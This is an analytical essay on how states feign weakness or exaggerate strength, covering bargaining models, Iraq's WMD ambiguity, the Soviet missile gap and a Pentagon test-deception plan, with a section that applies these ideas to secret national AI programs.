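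Thomas Schelling found it hard to explain why China hid its army before entering the Korean War. If China wanted to keep the Americans away from its border, a conspicuous early entry might have persuaded them to stop around Pyongyang. Hiding the army let China surprise them but gave up any chance of deterring them. Slantchev argues that China could not reveal the army without making it less effective, because UN aircraft might have destroyed it before it reached the front and Washington might have sent more forces. China's offer to tolerate South Korean troops north of the 38th parallel also looks like the modest demand in Slantchev's model, since it asked for less than China wanted and made China seem less determined than it was.

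The Americans rejected even that demand, so Korea is closer to the version of the model in which a feint carries a risk of war. China may also have already given up on deterrence. Slantchev accepts that the war may have been unavoidable by November, and that perhaps only open Soviet support could have deterred the United States by the time Mao Zedong decided to intervene. If so, China gave up no deterrence by hiding its army, and the episode was an ordinary surprise attack. Some historians think China's threats were credible and the Americans mistakenly ignored them, while others think China's leaders wanted to fight. The case shows why a state might face this trade-off, but one episode with disputed motives cannot show how often states feign weakness.

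A successful feint can also mislead the state that makes it. Suppose A has convinced B that A is weak. B then takes risks that would normally be good evidence of B's strength, such as moving an army forward. But A knows that it caused B's confidence, so it dismisses the signal. If B really is stronger than A thought, each side now underrates the other, and Slantchev suggests that only fighting may correct them.

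Capable states also have reasons to keep quiet in other models. In Trager's (2024) *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, a threatened state has options besides backing down or standing firm, such as mobilizing its own troops. A resolved state therefore sometimes conceals its plans, even though revealing them could have prevented a war. Unlike Fearon, Trager finds that cheap talk can be informative in this setting. In *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, two states start with no secrets and choose how much to invest in their militaries before they bargain. Each has a reason to keep the other uncertain about its choice, so their own strategies create the uncertainty that can lead to war.

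### Ambiguity as a substitute for weapons

Weak states can benefit from uncertainty too, by letting others suspect that they are armed. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power facing a small one that may be developing weapons of mass destruction. The small power decides whether to start a weapons program, which might fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who in this model never make mistakes. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack.

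The small power does not know what kind of leader it faces. A dove prefers peace whether or not the small power is armed, and a hawk prefers to attack either way. An opportunist attacks an unarmed state but leaves an armed one alone. If inspectors always reveal the truth, opportunists will attack the small power when it is unarmed, so it always tries to arm. If it refuses inspections, opportunists have to guess whether it is armed. The possibility of weapons then protects the small power even when it has none, so it has less reason to build them.

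People often call this "deterrence by doubt". *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (Benson and Wen, 2012) attributes the phrase to an Iraqi Republican Guard commander describing Saddam Hussein's policy. The doubt has to be reasonable. If everyone knew that the small power would rely on ambiguity and never build weapons, nobody would fear it. So in Baliga and Sjöström's model, the small power must still arm some of the time.

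In the model, a small power with weapons may choose not to show them because doing so could provoke the big power to attack. There is a small chance that the small power's leaders are dangerous, meaning they might share weapons with terrorists. Such leaders value the weapons most, so the big power may take an unexpected display as a sign that it is dealing with them.

An example with invented values shows how ambiguity can replace weapons without making the small power safer. Pursuing a weapons program lowers the small power's payoff by 0.44, and the program succeeds 80% of the time. If attacked, the small power loses 1.2 if it is unarmed and 0.2 if it is armed. The big power's gain from attacking an unarmed small power is equally likely to be anything from −0.5 to 1, and the gain is 1 lower if the small power is armed. If the big power leaves an armed small power alone, it loses 0.1 if the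 small power's leaders are ordinary and 2 if they are dangerous. Five percent of leaders are dangerous. Inspections themselves barely reduce payoffs. Solving the model with these values gives the following results.

| | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the small power is armed | 80% | 28% |
| Chance of an attack | 24% | 55% |
| Average loss to a small power with ordinary leaders | 0.62 | 0.66 |

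Every kind of big-power leader prefers ambiguity here, because it makes the small power much less likely to be armed. The small power saves money on weapons but is attacked more than twice as often, which leaves it slightly worse off overall. In about 12% of cases, a leader makes what Baliga and Sjöström call a mistake, attacking an armed state that the leader would have left alone after an inspection.

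The results change if weapons are cheap. The small power then arms almost as often under ambiguity as under inspection, and some opportunists prefer inspection. Baliga and Sjöström find that opportunists may then make tough demands for inspection, while doves and hawks send conciliatory messages because they only want the small power to stay unarmed. A tough demand produces information, but it also gives the small power a stronger reason to arm, since it can no longer rely on uncertainty about whether it has weapons.

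Benson and Wen are more skeptical about ambiguity. In their model, the big power can also pay the small one to give up its weapons verifiably. They find that ambiguity is best for both sides only under limited conditions, and that inspections are usually more likely to lead to peace without new weapons. The big power is also more willing to pay when it can check that the small one has disarmed. They note that 190 states had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires inspections, and only India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea had not. This is some evidence that states don't generally prefer ambiguity, although many of the 190 may never have wanted nuclear weapons and so gave up little by accepting inspectors.

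### Two adversaries with opposite fears

Ambiguity can be more attractive to a state with two enemies. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) considers a state with one adversary that would attack if the state were weak and another that would attack preemptively if the state were developing a strong military. Any clear statement about its strength would discourage one adversary from attacking but give the other a reason to attack.

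Suppose both adversaries think the state is equally likely to be weak or strong. The first will attack once it is at least 60% sure the state is weak, and the second once it is at least 60% sure the state is strong. If the state reveals the truth, one of them attacks. If it reveals nothing, both stay at 50% and neither attacks. This protection depends on poor intelligence. If each adversary has spies whose reports are right 80% of the time, a report of weakness makes the first adversary 80% sure, and it attacks. Hummel likewise finds that whether ambiguity works depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

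### Iraq before 2003

Saddam Hussein's Iraq seems to fit Hummel's model well, since Iran might have exploited signs of weakness and the United States might have attacked if Iraq looked strong. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and made the lifting of sanctions depend on the inspectors' work. Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological stocks but never convinced the inspectors of this. The United States invaded in March 2003, and CIA investigators found no credible evidence of the weapons that the US government had said were there. This raised the question of why Saddam had not done more to prove that they were gone.

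One answer is that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988. Much of the support for this comes from interviews that FBI agent George Piro conducted with him in prison in 2004. The Spokesman-Review quotes Piro's notes from 11 June, in which Saddam called Iran "the major factor" in the refusal to let inspectors return and said he was more worried about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about the American response. According to the same notes, reported by CBS News, he thought Iraq could have absorbed another American strike. He told Piro separately that he had expected only a limited attack.

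Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for weapons after the invasion, said Saddam "created a certain ambiguity" with Iran in mind, according to the Butler Eagle. The newspaper also noted that Hans Blix, the former chief UN weapons inspector, had suggested in 2003 that Iraq kept up the appearance of having weapons to deter an attack. Baliga and Sjöström cite a postwar study of Saddam's decisions, which found that he told his inner circle Iraq had no such weapons but rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

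The prison interviews are weak evidence by themselves. Saddam was explaining a disastrous decision after the fact, and he had reason to present it as strategy. *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (Battle, 2009) notes that Piro was often openly skeptical of Saddam's recollections. The bluff theory is also hard to reconcile with the times when Iraq cooperated, since anything that convinced the UN that Iraq was disarmed would have revealed the same thing to Iran.

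Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, explains Iraq's behavior differently. Iraq's leaders had to decide how much to admit about weapons programs they had hidden in the past. Each new admission showed that Iraq had lied before, which made an end to the sanctions less likely, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. Saddam also had trouble getting officials to carry out his decisions, and some feared that a disclosure would anger him even if he had authorized it. Braut-Hegghammer has also described disagreements inside the Iraqi state over what to disclose and what to deny.

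*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a 2025 chapter by Reid Pauly, gives a detailed account of this dilemma, based partly on Saddam's recordings of his meetings, which American forces captured in 2003. In 1991 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil successfully argued that Iraq should declare only what the UN already knew about. Iraq then secretly destroyed most of the undeclared items. It also destroyed records that could have proved this, so it could not demonstrate its compliance later.

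In August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan and began telling inspectors what he knew. Iraqi officials assumed their secrets were out, so they packed documents and other material from the weapons programs into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on a farm Kamil owned, and hinted to inspectors that they should look there. The CIA later judged that this was a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face. But the new information showed that Iraq had done more to turn biological agents into weapons than the UN had suspected, and Western governments took it as proof that Iraq was good at hiding things. Pauly argues that this reaction confirmed Iraqi leaders' fears about being honest.

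The recordings suggest that by then Saddam and his advisers doubted that cooperation would ever end the sanctions. American officials gave them good reason for doubt. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In a 1998 meeting Saddam told his colleagues, "We have nothing; not even one screw." Iraq stopped cooperating that year and kept inspectors out until late 2002. Pauly thinks Braut-Hegghammer puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement, because the United States never credibly promised to reward disarmament.

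Both accounts face objections. The UK's Iraq Inquiry quotes Duelfer's finding that Saddam dominated the regime so completely that its strategic intent "was his alone", which seems hard to reconcile with a problem of control. But a dictator can set policy alone and still depend on frightened subordinates to carry it out. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that Saddam deliberately obscured what Iraq was doing, even after inspectors returned in 2002, rather than trying and failing to prove that Iraq had disarmed. But Blix remembered the Iraqis making an "almost frantic" effort at that time to find evidence and provide people to interview. Pauly concedes that his theory that states stop complying when they expect punishment anyway does not explain why Saddam let the inspectors back in.

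Pauly reports finding no new evidence that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran, Israel or opponents at home. The recordings are stronger evidence than the prison interviews because they show what Saddam told his advisers at the time. Deterring Iran could still have been one motive, especially between 1998 and 2002, when Iraq refused inspections. But the fear of admitting past violations better explains the whole period. It can account for the handover of the documents in the henhouse, which Saddam would have had little reason to allow if he were trying to look dangerous to Iran.

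Iraq is also a poor test of whether ambiguity deters. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a state can end the doubt at any time by admitting inspectors. Iraq had destroyed the records that inspectors needed, so it could not end the doubt quickly even when it wanted to. The United States might also have attacked regardless of what the inspectors found. President George W. Bush said in April 2002, "I have made up my mind that Saddam needs to go." If he meant it, he was what Baliga and Sjöström call a hawk, and ending the doubt would not have prevented the war.

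### What this implies for a secret AI program

None of these studies is about AI, so their reasoning applies here only by analogy. Slantchev's model suggests that a state with a secret AI capability should feign weakness only if its rival has a useful response that it would not use against a weak opponent. In the worked example, that response must cost between 0.05 and 0.30. If it costs less, the rival will arm against everyone, so looking weak gains nothing. For example, a government that can easily disconnect its weapons from outside networks may do so whatever it believes about foreign AI. If the response costs more than 0.30, the rival will not arm even against a strong opponent, so a strong state might as well show its strength and ask for a better settlement.

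The rival must also be able to respond in time. In the model, B can arm after the talks fail and before the fighting starts. A cyberattack planned by AI might be over before the victim could respond effectively, in which case the attacker would lose nothing in the coming war by looking strong during the crisis. But most rivalries last much longer than one crisis. A government that reveals its AI this year may give its rival several years to repair its networks or train a comparable model, so it could still have good reason to hide a capability that nobody can counter quickly.

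Feigning weakness is harder for a state that rivals already suspect of being strong. American laboratories openly hold back their best models, so the United States probably could not convince China that it had no hidden AI capability just by behaving modestly. In the worked example, a strong state can feign weakness only 6% of the time if its rival starts out 80% sure that it is strong. A state with no famous AI companies could hide a strong capability more easily, if it had managed to build one.

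Slantchev also assumes that a state knows whether it is strong. A government with an untested AI weapon could accept a poor settlement to keep the weapon a surprise and then find that it fails.

The case for ambiguity as a substitute for weapons looks weaker for AI than for nuclear arms. It depends on the small power being willing to stop building once rivals' doubt about what it has is enough to protect it. Baliga and Sjöström say their argument for ambiguity holds only if the other benefits of having the weapons are not too important. Companies and governments have many reasons besides deterrence to build better AI, including profit and scientific research. If they would build it anyway, ambiguity does little to slow them down, and rivals can still misjudge what they have and attack by mistake. The argument might still apply to AI systems with no civilian use, such as software designed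 to jam a particular country's air defenses.

Two other assumptions in Baliga and Sjöström's model fit AI badly. The first is that secret weapons help a state defend itself once an attack begins. An AI system may be useless by then if the attacker's first strike destroys the data center that runs it. The second is that an attack removes the threat completely. A state can store copies of a trained AI system in several places, so sabotaging one site may only delay its program. An AI system is also much easier to copy and hide than a missile factory, so an inspector who finds nothing learns less, and a refusal to admit inspectors under an AI agreement would be harder to interpret.

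Hummel's model could apply to a middle-sized state whose neighbor would exploit any weakness and whose stronger rival would try to stop it from getting ahead. Ambiguity would protect such a state only if both countries lacked good intelligence on it. They might be able to count its data centers and estimate their power use, but it would be harder to find out what its best model could do. The state could therefore stay ambiguous more easily about its software than about its hardware.

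All the models treat a government as a single decision-maker that knows its own capabilities. Iraq's leaders struggled to get accurate disclosures from their own bureaucracy, and an AI program could have a similar problem. Its engineers might hide failures from ministers, or a company might know more about its model than the government that uses it. A rival that saw contradictory statements might then suspect deception when the officials making them did not know the truth.

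## Soviet missile claims, the missile gap and other Cold War exaggeration

In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union was weak in long-range nuclear weapons and wanted to look strong. It had four launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, but many Americans came to believe that it had, or would soon have, hundreds of such missiles. The CIA has since declassified many of its estimates, so historians can compare American beliefs with Soviet forces year by year.

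### The bomber gap

American intelligence had earlier made a similar mistake about Soviet aircraft. At the Soviet Aviation Day display on 13 July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bisons, new bombers that might have had the range to attack the United States. US Air Force analysts assumed the Soviets had built about twice as many as they had shown. In 1956 the National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies, forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years.

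Popular accounts often say that the same aircraft circled back and flew past twice, which the journalist Fred Kaplan describes as a later theory that nobody had confirmed. His chapter is reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection. The display was only part of the evidence. Analysts worked out the floor space of the Moscow bomber factory from captured German photographs, then assumed that it ran two shifts, became more efficient with practice and would soon have a sister plant. They also believed that the Soviets wanted to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers. The production forecast looked sound because it matched this supposed need.

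Edward Proctor, who ran a CIA group studying the Soviet economy, used the numbers painted on the bombers' tails to find the error. The Air Force had assumed that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten. In photographs, the tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Proctor's team concluded that the batches contained five aircraft, which cut estimated production by about half. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. The two sides were still arguing in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, and attention turned to missiles.

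### Sputnik and the claims of mass production

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The same type of rocket, which Americans called the SS-6, put Sputnik into orbit on 4 October. The United States did not yet have a working ICBM.

In November a panel appointed by President Eisenhower and led by Rowan Gaither warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. The press obtained the secret Gaither report in December, and University of Oregon's *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise* connects it to the missile-gap charges of the 1960 election campaign. Also in November, the intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash program. The United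 States planned to have 24 by 1960 and 65 by 1961. The "missile gap" therefore compared an American schedule with a guess about Soviet production, and according to Kaplan there was no solid evidence for the guess. As the bomber forecast collapsed, Air Force analysts had essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number 500.

During the Suez crisis of November 1956, Soviet Premier Nikolai Bulganin hinted at a rocket attack on Britain, although the longest-range Soviet missile at the time could not reach England. Soviet claims grew bolder from 1957. In December 1958, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the visiting senator Hubert Humphrey that he had a rocket with a range of 9,000 miles and nowhere to test it. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, recounts that Khrushchev then circled Minneapolis, Humphrey's home city, on a map so that he would remember to spare it. On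 another occasion he said that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages from a machine". On 5 February 1959 he announced that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles."

Khrushchev combined real achievements with false claims about quantity. Anyone with a radio could pick up Sputnik's signal, and an American radar in Turkey tracked Soviet missile tests. The signal and the tests proved that Soviet engineers could build an ICBM, but did not show how many the factories had made. Foreigners could not enter most of the country, and National Security Archive (2020) notes that early American intelligence had no information on the numbers or locations of deployed missiles. Khrushchev could therefore exaggerate the number of missiles, and his listeners had reason to believe him because he had just been proved right about the technology.

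The rocket that launched Sputnik was a poor weapon. Its fuel had to stay extremely cold, so crews could not leave it in the missile for long, and each launch site needed a huge amount of supporting equipment. American analysts later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better model. The Soviet boasts hid this decision. Weapons and Warfare reports that Khrushchev later admitted the first missiles had been only "symbolic".

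A government may prepare for a threat that it thinks probably doesn't exist, although Fearon's argument implies that a rival should ignore boasts like these. Suppose that facing a large Soviet missile force unprepared would be 50 times as bad as preparing for one. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance that the force exists is above 1 in 50, or 2%. Khrushchev therefore only had to keep Washington from ruling out that he had hundreds of missiles, which he did in large part through secrecy.

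### The estimates and the actual numbers

CIA scientists began to doubt the forecast in 1958. By August the Soviets had test-fired only six ICBMs, and the tests had paused. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, knew that a new missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use. He concluded that the Soviets must have carried out more tests than the CIA had detected. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, had the claim investigated. The investigators found nothing to support it and suspected that Lanphier's Air Force sources had also counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

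A panel of outside experts concluded in August 1959 that the Soviet program was "deliberate", not a crash effort. The agencies accepted this in their next main estimate, approved in February 1960, but still forecast hundreds of launchers. The table shows that forecast, two later ones, and the totals American analysts eventually established. The figures count launchers because a missile without a launcher is of little immediate use.

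| | Main forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast, February 1960 | Main estimate, June 1961 | Main estimate, September 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mid-1960** | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| **Mid-1961** | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 10–25 (September) | 4 |
| **Mid-1962** | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | – | 38 |
| **Mid-1963** | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

For mid-1961, the Air Force's figure fell within the range the other agencies accepted, and all of their estimates were at least 35 times too high. The Air Force disagreed with them mainly about later years, because its intelligence chief thought the Soviets wanted decisive superiority and would keep building until they had it.

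The disagreement widened in the next estimate, in August 1960, which had 36 dissenting footnotes. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA document, records that the Army and Navy forecast 50 launchers for mid-1961, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200.

By then the failure to find Soviet missiles was beginning to suggest that there were few of them. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Nobody could find signs of activity on this scale. In the spring of 1960 an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only one, the test range. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and long-range missiles, argued that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos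 and medieval monasteries.

### Why Eisenhower could not settle the argument

Eisenhower doubted the missile gap from the beginning, partly because an aide had traced the bomber gap to bad assumptions about production. But much of his evidence came from secret sources. Since 1956, American U-2 spy planes had been photographing parts of the Soviet Union from about 80,000 feet. In August 1958, Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force who expected to run for president, told Eisenhower that the intelligence agencies were misleading him. Eisenhower answered that Symington's sources could not know everything senior officials knew. He did not mention the U-2 or the radar in Turkey, and nobody in Congress knew about the flights.

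The Soviets knew about the U-2 flights. Their radar had tracked the aircraft, and their diplomats had complained. Eisenhower could still have lost this source of intelligence by acknowledging it. An official admission would have confirmed that the United States was violating Soviet airspace and made it harder for Khrushchev to keep his protests private. Eisenhower took those protests seriously enough to stop the flights for 16 months at the height of the missile gap controversy. By concealing his intelligence sources, which were also clandestine capabilities, he helped Khrushchev's exaggeration survive.

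Eisenhower was hampered by a lack of proof as well as by secrecy. The U-2 had photographed the two main test centers but not most of the areas where the Soviets might have deployed missiles. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers before he could photograph a suspected missile base at Plesetsk, in northern Russia. The U-2 became public knowledge, but its flights over the Soviet Union ended without showing how many missiles the Soviets had deployed.

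Official forecasts also made it hard for the administration to simply deny a gap. In 1959 Eisenhower's defense secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor told Congress that there was no gap, because analysts were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Senators suspected that the administration had changed its methods to get a more favorable estimate. They questioned Dulles for hours in a closed hearing, where he declined to explain how the CIA learned about failed Soviet tests.

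John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. CIA director Allen Dulles briefed him that July, and historians still disagree about whether he kept believing in the gap afterward. The briefing would not necessarily have changed his mind, because the CIA was still forecasting 150 Soviet launchers for the summer of 1961, more than twice the 65 Atlas missiles in the old American schedule.

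### Satellites, a spy and the September 1961 estimate

In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights over the country had. Each picture showed less detail than the U-2's but covered far more ground. Over the next year, photographs showed that many suspected missile sites either were not missile sites or had barely begun construction.

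In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge missile program when it was practically nonexistent. Analysts could not yet be sure he was reliable, and the June 1961 US estimate still put the number of Soviet launchers at 50 to 100. The US Army and Navy correctly put it at "a few".

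In early September, with Berlin in crisis, the White House asked the CIA for an urgent update. The agency's acting director, Cabell, told President Kennedy in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 6* that the figure of 50 to 100 was "probably too high". Two weeks later the agencies lowered it to 10 to 25, and only the Air Force disagreed, with an estimate of about 50. On 25 September the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had earlier promoted the missile gap, published the main conclusion of the new secret estimate.

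The government made its own announcement on 21 October 1961, in a speech to business leaders by Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense. In excerpts printed in Time magazine, Gilpatric described American forces in some detail, including 600 heavy bombers, and said that the United States could do at least as much damage after a surprise attack as the Soviets could do by striking first. The excerpts contain no count of Soviet missiles and do not mention satellites. Gilpatric came closest to explaining how Washington knew when he said that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to accept "Kremlin boasts", as quoted by Realtime1960s, a website that retells the news of the period.

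Gilpatric's speech was a selective disclosure that announced the conclusion and kept the source secret. It allowed Kennedy to do what Eisenhower could not, because Kennedy had better evidence and was willing to ask the public to take the conclusion on trust. Gilpatric recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986) that Kennedy read the speech in advance and that the White House, the Pentagon and the State Department worked on it. They wanted to warn Moscow over Berlin and to reassure NATO allies, whom Washington was asking to strengthen their conventional forces.

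### Ellsberg's four missiles

Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who worked on American nuclear war plans and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, told The Real News Network that in September 1961 a colleague at the Pentagon showed him, without authorization, a new estimate that the Soviets had four ICBMs. In an interview with the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2018), he said the United States had about 40 at the time. The American Prospect (1994) also reports that a 1961 National Intelligence Estimate showed only four Soviet ICBMs, all at Plesetsk.

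The text of the estimate does not contain this number. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* of 21 September 1961 puts Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers. The low end allowed for the possibility that the Soviets could fire only "a token ICBM salvo from a few launchers", at the test range and perhaps at Plesetsk. The high end allowed for sites that American satellites had missed.

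Analysts reached the figure of four later. A 1963 estimate, also published by the Office of the Historian, records that the Soviets had limited the first-generation missile to four launchers at one complex. Ellsberg may have heard an informal count of the launchers that analysts were most confident about, or he may have combined the 1961 revelation with the later figure. He was also imprecise about the earlier estimates, recalling the CIA's 1961 figure as about 120 when the June estimate was 50 to 100.

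Ellsberg was right about the Soviet total but probably wrong about what the September estimate contained. His figure of 40 American missiles is plausible, since the earlier schedule called for 24 in 1960 and 65 in 1961. The American Prospect's figure of 185 ICBMs in autumn 1961 is much harder to reconcile with that schedule. By Ellsberg's figure, the United States led by about ten to one, and it would still have led if the Soviets had had 25 launchers.

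The September estimate also credited the Soviet Union with 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. Khrushchev was bluffing about his ability to hit the United States, but by then he could carry out his threats against London and Paris.

### Who was responsible for the error

Soviet deception probably caused less of the American overestimate than Khrushchev's boasts suggest. The forecast of 500 missiles dates from November 1957, more than a year before he announced mass production, so the boasts cannot have produced it. The main American forecasts fell in 1959 and 1960, even as his claims grew louder. The boasts did have some effect inside the government, since two CIA papers in 1959 accepted as fact that mass production had begun. That effect may have slowed the correction.

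Soviet secrecy mattered more, because it left analysts to fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions. They calculated how many weapons the Soviet Union would need to achieve what they thought it wanted, then estimated how many its factories could produce at full capacity. This method is biased upward, because a country rarely builds everything it could. The analysts also made the more reasonable mistake of assuming that the Soviets kept testing the SS-6 because they planned to deploy it.

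Each military service tended to estimate the Soviet threat in a way that suited its budget. A large Soviet missile force justified more American bombers and missiles, which the Air Force operated, while a small one left more money for the Army and Navy. The services had access to much the same evidence, yet the Air Force forecast 700 Soviet launchers for mid-1963, while the Army and Navy forecast 200. Ellsberg remembered Air Force colleagues calling the low estimates treasonous. But self-interest does not fully explain the estimates, because in 1960 even the Army and Navy expected 50 launchers by mid-1961, and the CIA, which did not buy missiles, expected three times as many.

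The low estimates did not necessarily come from better judgment either. The head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had built an atomic bomb, so other analysts had some reason to discount the Navy's view.

Politicians and contractors then spread the most alarming figures. Symington relied on Air Force sources and on Lanphier, whose company stood to sell more missiles if the threat was large. Most RAND strategists saw only Air Force figures after 1958, when the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors. They tested their conclusions against a Soviet attack of 150 or 250 missiles, which they considered small, and did not know that other agencies were forecasting 50.

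### What the bluff won and what it cost

Khrushchev wanted the Western powers out of West Berlin, which lay deep inside communist East Germany. In November 1958 he gave them six months to accept a settlement, but NATO refused and he let the deadline pass. He set another in June 1961, and on 13 August East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. The wall stopped the flight of refugees, which was an important gain, but it stood on territory that communist forces already controlled. Western troops stayed in the city, and Khrushchev never got the treaty he had demanded.

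Khrushchev dropped his second deadline on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke, so the speech can't be credited with ending the crisis. Alsop's column had appeared three weeks earlier, however, and Khrushchev may already have suspected that Washington knew the truth. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever tested. The test demonstrated a real weapon, but one too big to be of much practical use. Cabell had predicted in September that the Soviets might test an unusually large bomb to strengthen their military image.

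The bluff may still have helped Khrushchev. It raised Soviet prestige while he cut spending on conventional forces. It may also have discouraged an American attack when the Soviet Union was most vulnerable, although there is little sign that Eisenhower was considering one.

After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States spent heavily to start or accelerate about a dozen programs for attacking the Soviet Union, the largest of which was the Minuteman missile. According to Gilpatric, the Air Force first wanted several thousand Minutemen and later asked for 2,000, and Kennedy approved 1,000. Ellsberg said that Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, could not justify more than about 400 but expected to be impeached if he bought fewer than 1,000. When officials reviewed American plans in light of the new estimates, they asked whether the planned forces were large enough but not whether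 they were too large, according to Raymond Garthoff, who took part. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson, once a leading critic of Eisenhower's missile policy, said, "We were building things we didn't need to build."

Khrushchev's bluff was only partly responsible for the build-up. The Air Force wanted the missiles anyway, and the final decisions came after the gap had disappeared. But the bluff made restraint politically harder. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the missile gap set patterns in the arms race that lasted throughout the Cold War.

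Once his missile claims were exposed, Khrushchev had a new problem, because the Americans knew he was far behind. Weapons and Warfare says American officials debated whether to tell him they knew, given the risks. One possible response was to move shorter-range missiles closer to the United States, and in 1962 he planned to put 40 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers that summer, so the plan would have roughly doubled the Soviet land-based launchers that could hit American territory.

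Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba about seven months after Gilpatric's speech, so the speech may have influenced him, but his motives remain disputed. He said he wanted to protect Cuba, which US-backed Cuban exiles had invaded in April 1961. He also resented American missiles in Turkey and still wanted leverage over Berlin. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Gilpatric called the deployment an important tactical step that would complicate matters in NATO and Berlin, not a major strategic move. The exposed Soviet weakness probably made the deployment more attractive, but it is impossible to know whether Khrushchev would have sent the missiles without it.

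After learning that they had overestimated Soviet missile forces, American analysts began to underestimate them. The CIA's *Part II Soviet Strategic Force Development from Intentions and Capabilities* says that forecasts in the 1960s tended to be too low because analysts did not realize how much the Soviet leadership would sacrifice to match the United States.

### An American deception plan

The United States prepared its own exaggeration in the 1980s. In the Homing Overlay Experiment, the Army tested whether an interceptor could destroy a nuclear warhead in space by colliding with it. The first three interceptors missed in 1983, and the fourth hit its target on 10 June 1984. In 1993 the New York Times reported claims by former officials that the Pentagon had rigged the successful test as part of a program to trick the Soviet Union into wasting money on countermeasures. Congress, which was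 paying for missile defense, may have been deceived as well.

An investigation by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, confirmed in July 1994 that there had been a deception program. The Pentagon planned to set off an explosion on the target if an interceptor narrowly missed, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. In the early tests the interceptors missed by too much for an explosion to be convincing, and the Pentagon dropped the plan before the fourth test.

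The auditors found no evidence that the Pentagon had faked the 1984 hit. The test data were consistent with a real collision, and the interceptor had found the target with its own heat sensor, not by following a radio beacon as the former officials alleged. But they also found that the Army had made the target easier to detect by heating it before launch and having it fly side-on to the interceptor. The hit was therefore weaker evidence of how the system would perform against a real attack than a casual observer might have assumed.

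The audit shows that the Pentagon was willing to try the kind of deception Mahnken later suggested, in which a state hints at a capability it may not have. It does not show that the program fooled Moscow or changed Soviet spending.

### What made exaggeration possible and what ended it

In both Soviet cases, outsiders could see that a weapon existed but not how many there were. The exaggeration lasted as long as counting remained difficult. The Bisons were relatively easy to count because they flew from a factory in Moscow, where attachés could photograph their tails. Missiles could be almost anywhere in the world's largest country, so American analysts had to show that hundreds of launchers did not exist.

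They managed this even though, in September 1961, they had good photographic coverage of only a little more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to deploy ICBMs. They had found five confirmed or possible launch complexes. If the Soviets had really had 200 launchers, in 25 complexes of eight, and each complex had an independent 50% chance of being in the photographed half, the chance of finding five or fewer would have been only about 0.2%. The photographs were therefore strong evidence against a large, scattered force, but much weaker evidence against one hidden complex, which would have had a 50% chance of being missed.

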